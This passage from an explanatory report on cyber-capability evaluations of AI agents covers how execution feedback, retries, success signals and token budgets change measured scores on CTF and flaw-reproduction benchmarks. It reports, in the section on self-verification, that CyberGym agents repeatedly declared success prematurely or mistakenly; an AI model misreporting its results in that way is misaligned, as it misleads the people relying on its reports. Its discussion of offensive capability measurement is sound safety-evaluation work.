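*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) reports gains at the low end. It tested six older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1-mini, on 1,651 programming contest problems in five languages. Two rounds of feedback raised the share of problems solved at the first sample by only 0.05 on average. Drawing five fresh samples instead of one typically raised the share by up to 0.10 or 0.12. Feedback also added 0.05 to the five-sample score, so it helped with some problems that repeated sampling had missed.

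Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used the tightest design, in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. Their task was defensive: models had to write code that both works and resists attack. They saved each model's first program and tried every type of feedback on that same program, so any later difference had to come from the revision. The model saw results from one set of tests and could revise at most twice. They then judged the success of the final program on a hidden set of tests, which covered different behaviours and attacks.

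Across 465 starting programs, feedback containing every error log turned 83 failures into successes and broke three programs that had worked. A shorter, prioritised version of the same feedback repaired 80 and broke none. Each version did better than the other in six cases, and they tied in the remaining 453. Telling the model about a failure helped, but how the researchers presented it made little difference. The study covers only 31 tasks, and none of its comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction, so the individual repairs are stronger evidence than the average rates.

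### Why the gains differ so much

Feedback can help only when a failure shows up during the run and the model then fixes it. As long as revisions don't break working programs, the gain is a product of two rates:

gain = (share of programs with a visible failure) × (share of those that the model repairs)

Liang and colleagues counted both for the prioritised feedback, on each of their three benchmarks:

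| Benchmark | Programs | Visible failure | Repaired, of those | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 135 | 113 (84%) | 44 (39%) | 33 points |
| SALLM | 220 | 118 (54%) | 32 (27%) | 15 points |
| CodeGuard+ | 110 | 21 (19%) | 4 (19%) | 4 points |
| All | 465 | 252 (54%) | 80 (32%) | 17 points |

The same feedback raised scores by 33 points on one benchmark but by only 4 on CodeGuard+, where most programs already passed the visible tests, so the models usually received no feedback. Of the 213 programs that passed every visible test at the start, 12 failed the hidden tests. Extra rounds could not have repaired these 12, because passing the visible tests triggered no feedback.

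Task selection can also distort the result. In an earlier pilot, Liang and colleagues picked three CodeGuard+ tasks partly because they gave the model a failure to learn from. The gains looked large but shrank when the researchers included all 11 suitable tasks.

These two rates explain much of the difference between the ABAP study and PROBE. About 85% of GPT-5's errors in ABAP were syntax errors, and a compiler normally reports where such an error is. GPT-5 presumably knew how to solve most of the tasks, because they came from a Python benchmark that is easy for it, and lacked only the details of an unfamiliar language. In PROBE, GPT-4.1-mini's Python programs almost always compiled. Most of those that failed ran but gave wrong answers, and fixing a wrong answer may require a different algorithm.

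The wording of PROBE's feedback made this worse. For a compilation or runtime error, the model received the error text. For a wrong answer, it received only a notice that the program had failed the tests, without the failing test or the expected output. Such a notice is closer to a success signal than to program output. Most of PROBE's improvement came from fixing compilation errors. The largest gain was in Rust, which has a strict compiler and detailed error messages. Compilation failures there fell by 8 points, but wrong answers rose by 3 points because some of the programs that now compiled had other faults.

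The second rate also depends on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same kind of build log from Jin and colleagues, but only GPT-5 kept editing. In the ABAP study, two of Alibaba's Qwen coding models started reasonably well but hardly improved. Codestral, a 22-billion-parameter coding model from the French company Mistral, stayed at zero throughout. It mixed explanations into its code, so the test system couldn't extract the program, and feedback about syntax couldn't fix that.

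On some tasks, feedback didn't help even the strong models. Wallraven and colleagues found that, after five rounds, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved nearly every task in either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of repetitions. They take this as a sign that feedback removes syntactic obstacles but doesn't supply understanding the model lacks.

The first rate should be high for offensive tasks, because an exploit that doesn't work usually fails visibly as soon as the agent runs it. The program doesn't crash, or the flag doesn't appear. Apparent success is also less likely to be misleading. In Liang and colleagues' study, feedback helped 147 more programs pass every visible test, but 38 of those still failed the hidden ones. A crash in the debugger, by contrast, is usually sufficient proof. This is probably why the study by He and colleagues found such a large loss when execution was removed.

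Even for models released in 2026, the bottleneck is fixing a failure once its cause is known. *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, on 55 CTFs about exploiting compiled programs and on 10 real software flaws. Every model had the same simple scaffold, tools, budget and feedback. The models were much better at locating the cause of a failure than at writing a correct fix, and their revisions often made no progress or broke something that had already worked. On the real software, none of the ten attempts at reproduction met all of the grader's conditions, which included causing the specific crash in question. The models could execute code in every run, so the results don't measure how much worse they would do without it.

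### Whether feedback replaces written guidance

If an agent can see from program output what went wrong, it may need fewer instructions about how to proceed. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about agent skills, which are packages of written advice that an agent loads before or during a task. On SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark, skills had raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points across 11 fields, ranging from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare.

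Chacko and colleagues reanalysed 180 runs of an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted each of 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times with each of four amounts of written guidance. The model and its tools stayed the same.

| Guidance | Length in tokens | Runs solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% |
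| Structured templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% |
| Everything combined | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% |

The difference between the least and the most guidance was 8.9 points, or four runs, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.71 across the four conditions). A test for a steady upward trend was not significant either (p = 0.25). The fullest guidance was about 61 times as long as the tool descriptions, and Chacko and colleagues think the gain, even if real, does not justify the extra length.

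More guidance also didn't always help. On one task that required inferring a secret from how long a program took to respond, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with the templates but only one of three with everything combined, because the added lessons had steered it towards an unsuitable method. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that three runs per condition are too few to support strong conclusions.

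They attribute the small effect to what they call feedback bandwidth. The agent's tools returned results quickly and in a fixed, structured format, and the same action always produced the same result. They argue that in such an environment the agent can learn from the tools most of what the written advice would have told it. Advice can add more in healthcare tasks, where feedback is slow or missing.

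The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every run had the same rich feedback. Testing it would require varying feedback quality and the amount of guidance together, as Chacko and colleagues propose. The data also fit the simpler explanation that the agent had little room to improve, since it solved 78% of runs with almost no guidance.

The data also don't show that guidance is worthless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, which includes the SkillsBench average. The study had 45 runs per condition and would have needed roughly 285 to detect a true difference of 8.9 points with 80% power.

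In other results, however, written guidance helped agents that could run their code. The system built by He and colleagues included written guidance in the form of a memory of attack strategies and lessons from earlier tasks. With execution switched on, removing that memory cut the success rate from 60.0% to 40.0% on BountyBench's exploitation tasks and from 31.5% to 22.6% on CyberGym. The bandwidth explanation could still be correct, since these agents worked with ordinary command output, which is less structured than what Chacko and colleagues' agent received, but most agents also see ordinary command output.

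Adding the task statement missing from Naptime's prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 0.46, even though the model already had a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check on its answers. A model can use program output to recognize that its input failed to exploit a flaw only if exploiting one is already its goal. An evaluator can probably leave out 36,000 tokens of advice without understating a strong model's capability by much, but every test should state the goal clearly, since doing so adds very few tokens.

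## What retries and success signals add

In addition to program output, many of the tests in the last section gave the model extra attempts and a check on its answers. Both can raise a score even if the model never sees its program run. They can also exaggerate what the model could do to a target that allows only one try.

Evaluators may let a model retry in a fresh trajectory, resubmit within one trajectory, or resubmit with a success signal, and published scores often mix these. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each Cybench challenge three times, let the agent submit up to three flags per run, and averaged the runs. They call this average pass@1, although a run counts as a full success even if only the third submission is correct. Their best score, 94.1% for GPT-5.5, includes the benefit of resubmission but not of fresh attempts. Readers who see only "pass@1"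 could easily assume it includes neither.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Luck has a large effect on that count. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced the effect by running more than k attempts and averaging over every possible group of k. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

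pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures.

Suppose a model solves a task in one of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 1/12, or 8%. There are 924 ways to choose six of the 12 runs, and 462 of them leave out the successful one, so pass@6 is 1 − 462/924, or 50%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 1/12 and k = 6, gives only 41%. Chen and colleagues warn against this shortcut because it underestimates pass@k on average.

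For a single task, even the better estimate is very uncertain. If a model succeeds in one of 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 0.2% to 38%, so its true pass@6 could be anywhere from 1% to 95%. An average over dozens of tasks is much less uncertain, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can perform a particular dangerous task needs far more than 12 runs.

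The choice of k also greatly affects the score. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in earlier cyber tests, including three in the original Cybench paper, ten in the British and American institutes' report on OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a task that a model solves in 5% of attempts, pass@3 is 14% and pass@30 is 79%.

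The pass@k estimator needs at least k runs per task, so evaluators can't use it to compute a large k from a few runs. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast beyond that limit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They assume that the success rates of a benchmark's tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the observed successes and failures. They also make more of the attempts on the hardest tasks, since those determine how the score grows at large k. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

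The forecast assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which gives no task exactly zero chance of success. The predicted score therefore always reaches 100% eventually, and the method can't identify tasks that the model will never solve. The forecast also requires independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say that this rules out code repair guided by execution feedback. An agent's whole trajectory can still count as one attempt, as long as nothing carries over to the next.

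Any pass@k score also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle with knowledge of the tests pick the best of k answers. Their model solved 77.5% of programming problems when they used the tests to pick from 100 answers. When they picked the answer the model was most confident in, it solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% it solved with a single answer.

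Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found an even wider gap in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when they used majority vote or a scoring model to select one answer per problem, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods failed to select the additional correct answers. An attacker who can see whether each attempt produced a working exploit doesn't have this selection problem, so pass@k is a more realistic measure for much of offensive security than for mathematics.

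### Why extra attempts help less than the formula suggests

If a system has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This formula is correct for a single task but gives the wrong result when applied to a benchmark's average success rate.

An average success rate of 5% over 100 tasks could mean that the model has a 5% chance of solving each task, in which case it would solve about 40 of them if given ten attempts at each. It could also mean that the model always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, in which case more attempts would not increase the number solved.

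Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that their model solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of 36%. With ten attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the easiest, and would have an 84% chance of solving the middle one and a 5% chance of solving the hardest, for an average of 63%. If all three problems had the same 36% success rate per attempt, the average after ten attempts would be nearly 99%.

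*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how failure rates fall with repeated attempts. On any one task that the model can solve at all, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Across a benchmark, the unsolved share often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k, because a small number of tasks with tiny success rates account for nearly all the remaining failures. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) if and only if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0.

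In the case b = 1, suppose the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts therefore leave 9% of the tasks unsolved, compared with only 0.1% if every task had the average success rate of 50%.

Retries can help agents much less than they would if every task were equally hard. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, where each attempt was a complete trajectory with tools for browsing and editing the code. The model solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt. Five attempts solved 29.6%, compared with the 58% they would have solved if every issue had been equally hard, and 250 attempts solved 56%. Still, five attempts with this model solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet,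 the stronger models of the time, for less than a third of the cost.

Some tasks remained unsolved even after many attempts. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, an older family with little training on code, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming contest problems, and none solved any. On the same benchmark, Gemma-2B, a very weak model from another family, went from solving 0.02% of problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt per problem would probably have recorded zero for both.

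An evaluator who reports only pass@1 understates what a persistent attacker could achieve, and one who extrapolates from the average pass@1 across tasks can badly overstate it. Evaluators can avoid both errors by running the repeated attempts and publishing the number of successes on each task. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only after the model succeeds in two of five trajectories. Requiring more than one success is a sensible way to filter out flukes when tracking progress, but it is less suitable for a danger threshold. A model with a 10% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time.

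### Resubmission with and without a success signal

The arithmetic above doesn't apply to resubmission, because a model that can see its earlier answers may improve on them or get stuck on them. The effect of resubmission has to be measured by experiment. The most careful experiment is in the study by McFadyen and colleagues that AISI published in June 2026.

They tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering problems), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Each model produced five trajectories per task with a success signal and five without, using the same scaffold, tools and token budget.

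If a run stopped at the first correct answer, the model could infer from a request for another answer that its last one was wrong. In the condition without a success signal, the model therefore got the same acknowledgement after every submission, and the run continued even after a correct answer. In both conditions, the model was also invited to refine its answer or try something different. A separate model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent. McFadyen and colleagues also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model with enough submissions could have tried every option.

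A trajectory counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the score on the first submission:

| Benchmark | Gain without signal | Gain with signal | Average gain | Significant effect of the signal on eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 | No |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 | No |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | No |
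| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 | Yes |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, even when the model received no signal about whether its answer was correct. The signal made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission with a signal roughly doubled the share of questions solved. On the other four, the signal added 2 to 4 points to the gain from resubmission.

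The effect on TerminalBench was not significant, but a success signal could still have a small benefit there. The gain with a signal was 4 points larger than without one, a bigger difference than on SWE-Bench Pro, where the effect on eventual success was significant. Some of those 4 points may be due to chance, because the two sets of runs may have had different success rates on their first submissions. On FrontierMath, AISI used only 12 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit.

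The signal seems to have worked mainly by keeping models from settling on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without a signal ended because the model kept repeating itself. Successful runs took slightly more submissions on average with a signal than without one, so the signal didn't help models reach the correct answer faster. About nine in ten of the failed runs with a signal still ended in repetition, even though the model was told each time that its answer was wrong.

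Whether a model has tools to check its own work only partly explains how much a success signal matters. The signal mattered more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, than on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where they could run code. But it made no significant difference on HealthBench, where the models also had no tools, even though it gave them a partial score. Perhaps a partial score is of little use to a model that can't tell which criteria it missed.

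Answer length may also matter. Many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are short, and the models made long series of quick attempts, reaching 90% of their total gain only after 12 or 13 submissions. Some of that gain may have come from guessing informed by the success signal. A model can't guess a long random flag this way, so the 25-point gain is a poor guide to what a signal would add on a CTF.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total token budget. Splitting the budget raised scores by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, the three newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On the benchmarks with small gains, the model works with files and commands over many steps,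 as it does in a CTF. Splitting a fixed budget into shorter runs may therefore add little to a cyber score. This trade-off does not apply to an attacker who can pay for ten full-length runs.

### Retries on cyber tasks

None of these results comes from a cyber task. McFadyen and colleagues left their cyber runs, which always included a success signal, out of the analyses of resubmission and feedback. For the 71 CTFs, the data include only the final submission of each trajectory, so nobody can tell from them how often a model submitted wrong answers before the right one. The best study of success signals and resubmission therefore does not measure the effect of either on offensive work.

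Wei and colleagues tested an older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on three sets of CTF challenges, ranging from a high-school competition to Cybench. They raised the number of fresh attempts from 1 to 10 and the maximum rounds of interaction in each attempt from 10 to 30. Both changes increased the success rate significantly on all three sets, with diminishing returns. Extra rounds helped less when the agent got stuck repeating the same command, because they usually don't break the loop, whereas a fresh attempt can.

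Wei and colleagues' best-known result is that an attacker could improve the agent's performance by more than 40% with eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36. The baseline was a single-attempt success rate of 0.58 on 36 of the high-school challenges, so the improved rate was above 0.81. This was the best result of all the changes they tested, and it doesn't measure the effect of retries alone. They recommend that evaluators increase the attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

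Anthropic reported a larger gain for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software. The model scored 28.9% within the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw. With 30 trials per task and no cost limit, it reproduced flaws in 66.7% of the programs. The second test added both retries and a larger budget, so the retries contributed at most 38 points, assuming the larger budget did not lower the score.

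The same figures show the uneven difficulty that Schaeffer and colleagues describe. Even 30 attempts with an unlimited budget left a third of the programs unsolved, whereas three attempts would have brought the model's success rate to 64% if it had had a 28.9% chance on every program. Retries also helped the model find previously unknown flaws. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security*, it found them about 5% of the time, but in more than a third of projects when the tests were repeated.

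Varied attempts may solve more tasks than the same number of repeated ones. *CyberGym* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, ran four different agents with GPT-4.1, each at an average cost of about $2 per task. The agents had similar success rates, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best agent alone. The paper did not compare this with four runs of the same agent, which would surely have produced some of the improvement too.

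### Whether retries overstate the danger

A test that allows hundreds of submissions and confirms the correct one is very unlike a real break-in. Companies lock accounts and block suspicious addresses, and they don't tell attackers that an answer was wrong. A high score on such a test might reflect the retries and feedback more than the danger the AI system poses.

How far this objection holds depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts. If an attempt fails against a program on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can restart it and try again from the same point, as often as the budget allows. The attacker can't reset a live login page that locks an account after several failures, so each failed attempt changes what the attacker can do next. Wei and colleagues use pass@k for resettable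 targets and pass@1 for the others.

Wei and colleagues call the two kinds "non-stateful" and "stateful". McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for any benchmark on which the model's changes persist within a run. TerminalBench is stateful in their sense, but Wei and colleagues would count it as non-stateful because the evaluator can restore it perfectly before the next run.

The objection is weak for resettable targets, because the attacker can retry in private. Anthropic defends its 30 trials on the same grounds, noting that real attackers "can attempt many attacks". The success signal is usually realistic too, because the outcome of an offensive task usually shows whether it worked, as Wei and colleagues argue. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider a success signal most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, such as by running the code, and less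 realistic for open-ended expert questions.

The success signal matters less than it first appears, because it is realistic mostly on tasks where the agent can see the result anyway. Granting it there should inflate the score only slightly. It added the most on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark where a real user would have no such signal. The benefit of extra computing power also depends on feedback. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that extra computing power hardly helps where feedback is missing or delayed.

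Self-verification isn't perfect, though. *CyberGym* reports that its agents repeatedly declared success prematurely or mistakenly, even though they could run the target program. A success signal would have caught these mistakes, and a more careful attacker might have caught them too.

The grader can also be stricter than an attacker would be. CyberGym accepts an input only if it crashes the old version of a program and not the version in which the developers fixed the flaw. The agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed versions and so didn't count. Thirty-five of them still crashed the latest versions, and inspecting those revealed nine unknown flaws. An agent that stopped after finding one of these flaws would have failed the task, though a real attacker might value the new flaw more than the known one.

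Where the attacker can't check the result, an evaluator can withhold the success signal during the run and also score the run without using that signal to choose among submissions. Counting a trajectory as successful if any submission was correct assumes that someone will pick out the right one. McFadyen and colleagues took their runs without a signal and rescored them using only the first or only the last submission, which they think is closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro showed no loss, because models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. That explanation can apply only to scoring by the last submission, since the table above shows that later submissions added 12.7 points to the first. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best submission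 recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Scoring only the final submission doesn't change the score on AISI's CTFs, because the run ends once the model submits the correct flag. It would matter in a test without a success signal, where an agent could submit the correct flag, doubt it and then submit something else.

A pass@10 score overstates the threat to a single company that would lock the attacker out after the first failure. But a range such as The Last Ones starts each run from a clean copy of the network, so ten runs are more like one attempt on each of ten similar companies than ten attempts on the same one. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can accept a low success rate on each. If the chance of success is 5% per company and the outcomes are independent, the attacker has about a 40% chance of breaching at least one of ten companies, the same as with ten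 attempts on one target that resets after each attempt.

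## How large the token and turn budget must be

Ten attempts help an attacker very little if they all stop too early. Evaluators have to limit each run, because tokens cost money and a stuck agent may never stop on its own. They cap the tokens, the turns (a turn is one action by the model plus the result it gets back), the hours or the cost.

Early caps were often very low. Peters (2025), a self-funded study of time horizons on offensive cyber tasks, gave each model one attempt per task and at most 15 to 25 tool calls on the CTFs. The best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes, about a tenth of the horizon that METR, a research non-profit, had found for software tasks. Peters lists the caps as a limitation but also thinks the human times used for the CTFs may have made the horizons look short, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from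 the budget.

Some evaluations still use low token caps. In a 2026 test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave its models three million tokens per trial. AISI's trend line for cyber tasks uses a cap of 2.5 million.

### From trajectories to a capability curve

An evaluator doesn't have to repeat a test at every budget to see what the budget does. It is enough to run each trajectory up to the highest cap and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues define the curve for a single trajectory i as

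S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where t is the budget, s_i is the trajectory's final score and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The capability curve is the average of S_i(t) over all trajectories. On a CTF, s_i is either 1 or 0, so the curve shows the share of trajectories that had captured the flag within t tokens.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator runs five trajectories, each capped at 50 million tokens. One captures the flag after 3 million tokens, one after 12 million and one after 40 million, and the other two fail. The success rate is 20% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 20 million and 60% at 50 million.

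The evaluator knows exactly when the three successes happened, but knows only that 50 million tokens were not enough for the two failures. With a cap of 100 million, either failed run might have succeeded at, say, 70 million, and the three successes would not have changed. More tokens can therefore raise the curve but not lower it, so the success rate at the cap is a lower bound on what the same set-up could do with a larger budget. If the curve is still rising at the cap, runs were still succeeding when the evaluator stopped the rest, so the true rate is probably higher.

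This method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller budget. In a July review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) says that a long run and a set of shorter ones are comparable only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 5 million tokens may hurry. In a February note, METR (2026) says that an agent short of tokens might also "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the very end. The cap itself would then cause a jump in the curve just below it. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning a few tasks with a higher cap to see whether the jump moves.

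Budgets also depend on how the evaluator counts tokens. The scaffold resends the history on every turn, so most of the tokens in a long run are old text that the model rereads. An agent that takes 500 turns with an average history of 100,000 tokens reads 50 million tokens, even if it writes only one million. Some evaluators count text that the provider has cached, and others don't. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems outside cybersecurity, counts cached text. It argues that on a logarithmic axis this choice shifts a curve sideways without changing its shape, because the model can read only a limited amount per turn and the two counts therefore grow in proportion. If so, the shapes of curves can be compared between reports, but "50 million tokens" in one report may be a much smaller budget than in another.

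### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results much, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and stopped improving early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on models released in November 2025 and on earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the older parts of each run's history so that the run could continue after filling the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

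The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times as large as evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also benefited from the extra budget, but less.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It gains 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 20%, this model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a test capped at 2 million would measure only 5%. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

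The tests were cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model, so a frontier developer has little financial reason to use a smaller budget.

AISI cautions that this evidence covers only cyber tasks. It also says that it had enough runs to show that success rises with the budget but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could shift with more data. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model, but it suspects that the model matters a good deal because newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

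McFadyen and colleagues later looked at where those gains come from, using AISI's data on 71 CTFs and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They estimated by regression that the share of CTFs within a model's reach (solved in at least two runs) rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest. On the 27 CTFs that every model could solve, the newest used only about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. The newer models gained more from a large budget because they could use it on harder tasks, where the older models would have got stuck regardless of budget.

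### How the budget changes a time horizon

A time horizon looks like a property of the model, but it comes from success rates, and those depend on the budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its horizons on results from over a hundred software tasks. The evaluator fits a curve to the results on tasks of many lengths, and Peters gives its usual form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

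Here β is the logarithm of the time a human expert needs for the task, θ is the model's ability on the same scale, and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 50% when β equals θ, so θ is the logarithm of the 50% horizon. The success rate is 80% when a(θ − β) equals ln 4. If β and θ are natural logarithms, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/a). If a is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

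AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses the 80% horizon and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. On that basis the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, and in February AISI had estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI deliberately keeps the budget low so that old and new models stay comparable, knowing this understates what the models can do. Without the low cap, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon, because the fit has to locate the task length at which success starts to fall.

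In July, AISI published horizons for several budgets. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. For one recent model, the same change raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This divides the doubling time by 1.6, so 4.7 months, for example, would become 2.9. A government that tracked only the low-budget results would underestimate both the models' capability and how fast it was improving.

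The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. It exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI used a penalised fit, which gives an estimate even when a model fails very few tasks, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. It is safer to read the result as "longer than almost every task in the suite".

According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, a separate study by the research firm Lyptus Research also measured greater capability with a larger token budget. With help from ten professional security experts, the firm measured GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

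### Why a cap hits the longest tasks first

AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 CTFs and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum rose as a power of the time a skilled human would need, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs 62% more.

If a one-hour task takes at least a million tokens, an eight-hour task would take between 4.3 and 8 million. Under a cap of 2.5 million, an agent has enough tokens for a full attempt at the one-hour task but almost no chance of completing the eight-hour one, however capable it is. A fixed cap therefore removes successes on the longest tasks in the suite, which are the results the fit uses to estimate the horizon.

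AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. Taken literally, this means token use rises 1,000-fold at each step, while human time rises only 60-fold and then, for a working week, 40-fold. The exponent relating token use to human time would have to be well above 1.5. The fitted exponents are the better basis for planning a budget.

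The number of tokens a model needs for a task is only loosely related to how long the task takes people. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A strong model can evidently find a short solution to some tasks that take people all day.

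Factors other than the budget also hold models back. If the budget were the only limit, the fitted exponents imply that a 20-fold larger budget would lengthen the horizon 20 to 70 times, but the frontier horizon grew about sevenfold. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, helps explain the gap. According to the post, up to a certain task length a model needs more tokens simply because the job is bigger, just as a person needs more hours. Beyond that length, returns level off and each further improvement takes more and more tokens. A cap in the first range is hard to defend because it stops the model before it has had time to do the work. In the second range, an evaluator can reasonably ask whether the extra tokens are worth paying for.

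### Testing whether a curve has flattened

"The curve looks flat" is a matter of taste until someone defines it. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

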